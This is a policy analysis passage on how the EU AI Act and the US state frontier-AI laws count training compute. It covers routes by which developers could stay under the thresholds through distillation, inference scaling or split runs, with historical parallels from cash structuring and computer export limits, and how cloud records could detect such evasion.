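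Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if, for example, a company uses it internally for a process essential to providing a service to others.

### What goes into the EU count

The Act's upper threshold applies to "cumulative" computation. As a general rule, developers must count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The Commission treats everything a provider, or a contractor on its behalf, does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release, so a developer can't restart the count by giving a retrained model a new name. An unrelated company that modifies the model faces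 a separate test, set at a third of the original training compute.

Developers must also count the computing used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take more computing than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model generates its own data and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so generation accounts for about 77% of the total.

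Unlike TPP, the EU count treats all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations in the same time on the same chips, but each one still counts in full. The Commission excludes some computing, including tests of the model and failed experiments. Some of its other exclusions let developers gain capability without adding to the total.

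The state laws are much less detailed. They don't mention synthetic data or prescribe an estimation method. They do count integer operations, whereas the EU threshold refers only to floating-point ones. This difference matters little as long as developers train mainly with floating-point numbers.

### When a developer must tell the Commission

A developer must estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, because it has planned and allocated its computing by then. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the developer must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. In the notice, it gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

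A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must track the model's actual and expected computing throughout its life. The two-week notification period then starts when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can put the model in the upper tier itself and impose a fine.

California has no equivalent notice. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement about the company and its owners, but the statement does not have to give the training compute of the company's models.

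### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method uses the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In one of the Commission's examples, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

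The second method uses hardware time:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10²³ operations.

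The design formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it counts 37 billion parameters, a third of the EU's upper threshold, and 6.0 × 10²⁵ if it counts all 671 billion, six times the threshold.

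The higher figure is impossible given the hardware time DeepSeek reported. In 2.79 million chip-hours, its H800s could have performed only about 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations, even if they had run without pause at their 8-bit peak speed.

### A model that crosses the line after release

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

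A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 10% below the EU AI Act's upper threshold, so its developer can release it with only the lower tier's duties. If the developer trains it on another 2.5 trillion tokens a year later, adding 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

The model crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through the later training. The developer must notify the Commission earlier, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross, and it presumably knows this when it commits to the later training. If the developer had planned both stages from the start, it should have added them together and notified the Commission before the first stage.

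A developer could dispute the count because recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to computation that enhances a model "prior to deployment", and this model was already on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should keep tracking the total after release, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could release an early version just under the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards.

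Under the state laws the question doesn't arise, because even the larger total is only about a tenth of 10²⁶.

### How the two estimates can expose a false figure

A developer that declares 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute needs hardware records consistent with that figure. On H100s at 40% utilisation, the training would take 6.3 million chip-hours, or about 26 days on 10,000 chips.

Suppose the bills show that 10,000 H100s were used on the model for 60 days. At the same utilisation, they would have performed about 2.05 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the declared figure. The declaration could still be true if utilisation averaged only 18%, but the Commission would have good reason to ask why, and it can demand information from the developer.

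There may be an innocent explanation, such as breakdowns in the cluster or weeks of experiments that the count excludes. The two methods can give very different results. In one example, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the design formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. Utilisation was probably much lower than assumed, or the chips spent much of the time on something other than updating the parameters.

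Hardware time can therefore prove that a declared total is too high, as with V3, but it can only suggest that one is too low. A developer gaming the threshold would understate its total, so investigators also need training logs that show what the chips were doing.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. A reported total of 9.0 × 10²⁴ could therefore mean a true total as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The margin is ten times the 3% tolerance that an EU official described for the lightest drones. It makes a slightly low estimate hard to punish, especially one made before training. But it doesn't change the threshold, and a developer that knows its true total can't use the margin to report a lower one.

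Outsiders can check some of the inputs more easily than others. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but usually only the developer knows the number of training tokens. If a developer owns its chips, there is no cloud company to confirm its records of chip-hours. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

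### Revenue tests and small subsidiaries

The three state laws apply their fuller duties to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. For a company that trains very large models, the revenue test matters more. A developer below the revenue threshold must still publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework or audit, and the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

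Illinois will also require companies above the revenue threshold to hire an auditor. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

The laws count affiliates' revenue in the revenue test, so a company can't avoid the test by putting its model in a small subsidiary. A developer's affiliates are anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. If a group with revenue of $3 billion sets up a subsidiary with $5 million to train its largest model, the subsidiary counts as a large developer. Transferring the model after training doesn't help the parent either, because the laws define a developer as whoever trained the model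 or started its training.

An arrangement with a company that the group doesn't control might work better. California's law doesn't define control. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors, but a minority stake combined with a large computing contract would be hard to classify. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so several companies that share a training project could count as one developer.

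The disclosure statements in those two states must list everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, which would help officials find hidden common control. But only large developers have to file them, so a company that claims to be small doesn't have to provide the information officials could use to check that claim.

A start-up can also have a lot of money but little revenue. Suppose investors give it $2 billion and it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations before selling anything. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations implies about $70 million for 10²⁶ at 2024 prices, so the start-up could afford several such runs. It would still be a small developer under all three laws until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

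New York's original law would have handled this case better. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* adds that it expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed the amendment that introduced the revenue test, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Officials can check revenue more easily than spending on computing, and developers now face the same test in all three states, but revenue is a worse measure of who can afford to train a dangerous model.

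Companies are unlikely to limit their sales to keep revenue below $500 million, because giving up 1% of that revenue would cost $5 million, more than the maximum fine for a repeat violation. The revenue test is more likely to influence who owns the company that trains a model.

The EU's thresholds have no revenue test, so having little revenue doesn't help a subsidiary avoid them. If the subsidiary develops a model on its parent's behalf and the parent puts the model on the market, the parent is the provider.

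## Gaining capability that the training count misses

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different abilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways a developer can gain capability that the training count misses: training an existing model further, reusing another model, enlarging a model, or spending more computation on each answer. The paper predates the three state laws, so its American analysis covers only Biden's order and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The table compares the paper's estimates and proposals with today's rules.

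| Route | Estimated saving in training compute | EU count | US state laws | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | No figure | Counts | Counts | Count it only above 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse of another model | Up to about 10 times | Original model counts, at least for distilled versions | Not mentioned | Cover any model that learned from one above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
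| Enlargement | 20 to 76% | Operations count, with no allowance for the saving | Probably the same | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times, in return for 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

The savings are rough estimates because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes, mostly on models far smaller than today's.

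### Further training

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and mostly adapts abilities the model already has. But a developer could take a model below the threshold and retrain it on broad data until it matched a model above the threshold. The EU and the states close this gap by counting the compute from later training toward the model's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule that catches disguised retraining and ignores ordinary fine-tuning. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as compute rises, with an exponent of 0.15. Measured losses scatter by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. That takes

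0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%.

Reasoning models cast doubt on that figure. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, the research institute Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a 15% exemption would have covered it. Part of the gain came from o1's longer answers, but Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have produced almost no gain.

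In a similar case, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this training used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, though DeepSeek's own cost figures for R1 and V3 suggest it was nearer a twentieth.

The EU counts these operations but gives them the same weight as any others. Some related computing may not be counted at all. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a second model that grades the first one's answers, and Epoch AI finds that current rules leave out the computing used to build it.

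### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a "teacher" model can give its "student" a probability for every possible next token, which is more information than the one token that actually came next. Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss two similar methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained system demonstrates a task to a new one, which may later surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use an earlier system to shorten the training of its successor.

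Their estimate of "up to ~10x" combines results that measure different things. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation gave a 10- to 15-fold saving when the aim was to match the old system, but only a 2- to 5-fold saving when the aim was to beat it. Among language models, one set of distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance, a factor of 2.5. Another model used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute, but that comparison is not very informative unless the student is as good as the teacher.

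Epoch AI identifies three amounts of computing that go into a distilled model. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using the teacher's predictions for every token.

| Computing | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
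| Teacher's predictions | 2 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's training | 6 × 300 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The first two rows add up to 7.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's upper threshold. Adding the third brings the total to 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it, so the student's tier depends on whether the teacher's training counts.

Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act didn't address distillation. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines now include the original model's compute in the count for a distilled model. The article describes this for the lower tier, but the same principle would presumably put the student model in the example in the upper tier.

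The rule is harder to apply when the teacher belongs to a competitor, because the student's developer may not know how large the teacher is, let alone how much computing went into training it. The state laws don't mention teachers, and New York dropped its provision on distilled models when it adopted California's definitions.

A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market and sell only the student. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes this for a teacher that a company never uses in the EU, but says it might not work because the Act also lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities.

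Pistillo and Villalobos propose two corrections. Covering every student of a teacher above the threshold seems better, because it depends on a fact that a developer can't plausibly claim not to know about its own models. But it would also cover tiny models that retain little of the teacher's ability. The alternative, an EU threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for reused models, assumes that every developer achieves the largest saving. A model that saved only 60% of the compute would reach that threshold with the ability of one trained from scratch on 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the normal threshold.

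Developers can also use a stronger model to write training data. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pre-training budget, an unusually high share. More recent methods are harder to count. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to select and improve human-written text. The EU's rule on synthetic data covers some of this work, but Epoch AI doubts that a count of operations captures its effect.

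### Enlarging a model

A developer can copy a small model's trained parameters into part of a larger model, add new parameters and continue training. The larger model then needs less training than one that starts from random values.

The estimated saving of 20 to 76% comes from several studies of small models. The 76% saving was on an image model. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT-type language model, and a different method saved only 22.5% on a version of GPT-2. These percentages may not apply to a model thousands of times larger.

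The EU counts the computing used both before and after a model is enlarged, but the total is still lower than if the developer had trained the larger model from scratch. If training from scratch would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and enlargement halves that, the total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer stays in the lower tier.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a special EU threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ for enlarged models, or 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest saving, 76%. This hardly seems worth the trouble. A 76% saving cuts the compute needed by a factor of about four, and better algorithms, which double efficiency every nine months, give every developer the same saving in a year and a half.

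### More computation per answer

The fourth route needs no further training. A developer or user can have a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. They can also combine models or give them tools. Harned describes a system that combined six openly available language models and beat GPT-4o on a benchmark of chat responses.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can replace about 100 times as much training. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1 million times the normal computation per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training.

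Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude at the time of use is worth 0.7 of an order in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal computation would then perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8

or nearly 10²⁷. Its developer would have passed the equivalent of both the EU and the American thresholds without adding one operation to the count.

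To correct for this, Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra computation into training compute and adding it to the total. Ord objects that a threshold should identify dangerous models, but this one would depend on how somebody uses them. The same model may answer one customer in a second and work on another's problem for days. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would be easier to apply because developers know before release whether they have done such training. But reasoning training is now so common that the lower threshold could soon apply to most models.

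This route is less practical for developers whose models give many answers, because each answer takes more computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in the standard proportions has about 90 billion parameters, and one trained with 10²⁶ has ten times as many. For a 1,000-token answer, the small model normally needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the large one 2 × 10¹⁵. If the small model needs 100 to 1,000 times its normal computation to match the large one, each answer takes between 2 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training the small model instead of the large one saves about 10²⁶ operations, but the extra computation for answers cancels that saving after between 500 million and 5.5 billion answers.

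A chatbot with hundreds of millions of daily users would reach either number within weeks, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. Someone who needs only a few thousand excellent answers, for example to find flaws in a particular company's software, would never reach either. Cost therefore discourages mass-market use of this route but not some of the uses that worry regulators most.

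Developers can also train a model on the results of computation done at the time of use. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose each move, and its developers then trained the underlying model to predict the result of the search. Repeating the cycle made the model much stronger. Developers of a language model can similarly generate long answers that take a lot of computation, keep the good ones and train a new model on them. The EU would normally count this as synthetic data.

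### Whether the gains level off

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that extra computation helps a trained model only up to a point. Generating a thousand answers is useless if none is right, or if nobody can tell which one is. Pistillo and Villalobos report that gains usually level off after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation, except in mathematics and coding. Ord accepts that most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model of GPT-4's level.

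Even if the gains do plateau, that doesn't fix the present thresholds. Gains worth two orders of magnitude of training compute before the plateau would raise a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to the level of one trained with 10²⁵. The exceptions are also a problem because they include coding, which matters for cyberattacks.

The plateau can also move. Ord points out that OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show that any single model improves over the whole range. But it does suggest that developers can push the plateau back with better training methods, and o1's small training bill suggests they can do so fairly cheaply.

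The evidence from 2026 is indirect. *Beyond Training*, published in September, calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but it reviews possible controls and doesn't measure where gains stop. According to Epoch AI's 2026 research summary, the largest known training run is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. The pause is consistent with a shift towards other sources of capability, but companies may also have kept larger runs secret.

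A better test would run one model on many kinds of work and vary only the computation used per task. Until such results are published, the reply is plausible only for a fixed model and a fixed method. That is too narrow to support a legal threshold that lasts for years.

### Whether developers aim below the thresholds

A developer close to a threshold could get under it with little loss of capability. A developer that had planned to use 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop at 10²⁵ and lose a barely detectable improvement, according to the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used. The leading companies would have to cut far more. Grok 4's training compute was about 50 times the EU threshold, and no company could cut a plain training run by that factor and stay competitive. Any bunching just below the threshold should therefore appear among smaller developers and second-rank models.

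Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models. Six have estimated training compute of 1.0 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the AI Act's threshold. If developers were keeping models below the threshold to avoid regulation, there should be a gap in this range. But most of the six came out before the Act became law in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how developers behave now.

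The estimates are also too imprecise for a proper test. A single reasonable assumption moved Inflection-2.5, one of the six, across the threshold. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, for which the developer had reported that amount.

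When developers publish too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure is 7.9 × 10²⁴. According to Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models*, even records labeled "confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three. A group of models all trained with about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore appear spread between 3 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁵.

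Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it can't rule out that they exceeded it. Meta reported a figure slightly under the threshold for Movie Gen, its video model. An investigator would ask about a figure like that, but one model doesn't show a cluster just below the threshold, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold.

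There is no sign of bunching below 10²⁶ either. The highest estimate under that threshold is 6.4 × 10²⁵, for GPT-4.5. But the list ends before California's law took effect in January 2026, so it can't show how developers responded to the law.

More recent reporting also shows no sign of widespread avoidance. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. Some developers could still be keeping their models below the threshold, but many evidently accept the upper tier.

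*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper from June 2025, is the nearest thing to a developer's statement. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry, according to Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The paper warned that adding later modifications to the total could lead companies to skip minor safety changes to stay below the threshold.

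This is a prediction in a lobbying document, not an admission. Microsoft also wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and stop counting synthetic data, so it had a reason to stress the drawbacks. The danger it described is also narrow. Even a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can use another 10²³, about 1% of its total, before reaching the current threshold, and most fine-tuning takes less than that. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% exemption would remove the problem but would also leave training like o1's uncounted.

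Secrecy about training compute is weak evidence too. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have no compute estimate, and all eight come from OpenAI or Google. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, before either threshold existed. Companies have a commercial reason not to tell competitors how they build their models, and Microsoft calls the figure potentially "highly sensitive" in its paper. Withholding the figure from the public also doesn't hide it from the Commission, which developers above 10²⁵ must notify.

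Most of what might look like gaming has an ordinary commercial explanation. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth, a much larger model trained with an estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This resembles the scheme with a hidden teacher, except that Meta announced the teacher publicly. A simpler reason for distillation, according to Epoch AI, is that small models are faster and cheaper to run. Companies can also charge more for longer reasoning. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most computation per answer.

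No public evidence shows that a developer has used any of the four routes to avoid regulation, and Yew and colleagues' account of "FLOP-gaming" is a prediction. Developers do have an incentive to use these routes, and the data are too poor to rule out that some have. The European Commission could use its power to request information to check whether developers have cut the compute in their training plans without a technical reason, for example from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

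## Splitting training runs and computing clusters

A developer can also divide a training run, or the hardware behind it, into parts that each fall below a limit. American regulators have faced this problem twice before, with cash deposits and exported computers.

### Cash deposits and the test of purpose

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer can't avoid the report by visiting several branches in one day, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section requires a bank to add up all the cash it knows one person has paid in during a business day. But a customer could use several banks or come back the next day. According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a page from a manual for prosecutors, several appeal courts held that this was not a crime, and Congress made it one in 1986.

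FFIEC's *Structuring*, guidance for US bank examiners, defines structuring as making one or more cash transactions, of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, to evade the reporting requirement. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another law or takes part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

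The offence of structuring depends on the depositor's purpose because the deposits themselves are ordinary. A shop that deposits $9,000 every evening looks much like a drug dealer who deposits $9,000 to avoid a report. FFIEC warns against assuming that two deposits of $9,900, one on Monday and one on Wednesday, are structuring. The bank may need to look at the customer's history first.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered how much prosecutors must prove about the customer's state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. When a casino official explained the reporting rule, Ratzlaf visited local banks in a casino limousine and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes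 to four because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need only prove that the defendant meant to evade the report.

The Court had worried about people with milder motives, such as a business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit. The amended law exposes her to prosecution even if she owes no tax. The Court compared such conduct to lawful tax avoidance. For example, an 1862 stamp duty charged two cents on cheques of $20 or more, and someone could lawfully avoid it by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. Splitting a payment is lawful avoidance until a legislature prohibits it, as Congress did for cash.

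PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering replacing the $10,000 threshold with a higher one that would take account of how long a bank has known the customer.

### Linked computers in the 1990s

Before the US government limited exports of AI chips, it limited exports of fast computers, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the speed that defined a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS, and in 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. The table shows the limits for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The figures come from *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) and *President's Justification of the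 High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), both by GAO, Congress's audit office.

| Date | Fastest computer a US company could export to tier 3 without a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every 15 months. Officials were trying to keep up with the market, and chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001.

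The limit applied to each machine, but buyers could link several together. GAO found that people had already used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One of the clusters pictured in its report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. A four-processor computer rated at 24,000 MTOPS would need no licence, and linking three of them would give a nominal total of 72,000 MTOPS.

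Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer maker's software would automate. But a government with a weapons programme could supply that labour.

Buyers could also split a purchase over time. A congressional report, *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, describes a Defense Department warning that a foreign customer might buy a computer rated below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which nobody had to report.

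MTOPS was also an inaccurate measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the computer retrieved data from memory or moved it between components. Experts had found that a delivered machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type.

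The new formula described a single computer better, but a buyer could still link several. GAO also found that officials couldn't document how they had arrived at the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops. Since 2002 the government had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new limit.

### What the rule counts

AI laws can avoid the weakness of the computer limits by counting all the compute that goes into a model. Suppose a developer splits a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into three parts of 4 × 10²⁴, each at a different cloud company. The EU's count is cumulative, so the total is still 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the developer still has to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, it breaks the law, whatever its reason for splitting the run. Officials don't have to prove that reason, but they do have to find all three parts, which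 is harder than finding a single run.

Splitting has a much larger effect when a rule applies to each customer, data centre or cluster, because it can remove the duty itself.

| Rule | What it counts | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and US state AI laws | All the training behind one model | The duty remains but is harder to enforce |
| US cash reports | One person's cash at one bank in one day | The bank need not report; the customer commits an offence if that was the purpose |
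| Computer export limits | One machine | No licence needed |
| Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | One cluster with a fast network | No report needed |
| Customer checks in California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | One customer's use of a computing cluster | No check needed |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the executive order's cluster rule, which covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s can perform that many operations per second with 16-bit numbers. An operator with two separate clusters of 60,000 would not have had to report either one, although together they exceeded the limit by almost a fifth. As with the first chip export rule, a slower network was also enough for an exemption.

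Customer checks have a similar gap. SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify customers who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after the veto, objected that a customer could stay below the threshold at each of several facilities. It doubted that developers could ever spread the training of a leading model over thousands of sites, but said that most of the AI industry had reasons to try.

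Many of those reasons are innocent. Finding two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places is easier than finding ten gigawatts in one, and universities could pool chips that none of them could afford alone. If legislators made it an offence to split a training run to avoid a report, prosecutors would have to distinguish these cases from evasion, as they do when people split cash transactions.

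Adding up a customer's computing across all providers seems a better solution. Congress needed a purpose test for cash partly because banks can't add up every small deposit in the country. Far fewer customers rent enough computing to train a large model. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies partly does this by counting linked data centres as one, but it leaves out unlinked ones.

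### Finding the parts in cloud records

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud companies could detect most divided training runs. It sorts structuring into three categories. In sequential structuring, a developer trains a model in stages, using a different account or provider for each. In disaggregated structuring, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. In masking, a developer disguises training as another kind of computing.

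Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model.
- These companies can record how much computing, networking and memory each job uses without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

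Under the proposed method, the cloud company first screens each job by its total operations, its speed and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above any one of them counts as possible training. Because small jobs can add up, Seferis and Fist suggest a screening threshold of 10²⁴ operations when the legal one is 10²⁶. The company then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including those that run one after another and those that run in parallel and exchange data. If the total operations or the average speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

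The limit on computing speed is meant to stop a developer from disguising a large training run by spreading it over a longer period. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so that a customer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a leading model. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,100 H100s. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it would be about 110 H100s. Many ordinary businesses rent that many chips, so European inspectors would face far more false alarms.

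Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, and expect the number to be manageable because few companies train leading models. That is reasonable at a threshold of 10²⁶ but less so at lower ones. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests. If one job in a hundred were training, and the software classified both training and other jobs correctly 95% of the time, it would correctly flag 95 of every 10,000 jobs and wrongly flag 495. About five in six flags would be false.

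Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to deceive it. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computing that training requires. This is a good argument that masking would fail, provided the thresholds are low enough. But they ran no experiments to support this or the rest of their case, and they didn't try the method on real cloud records.

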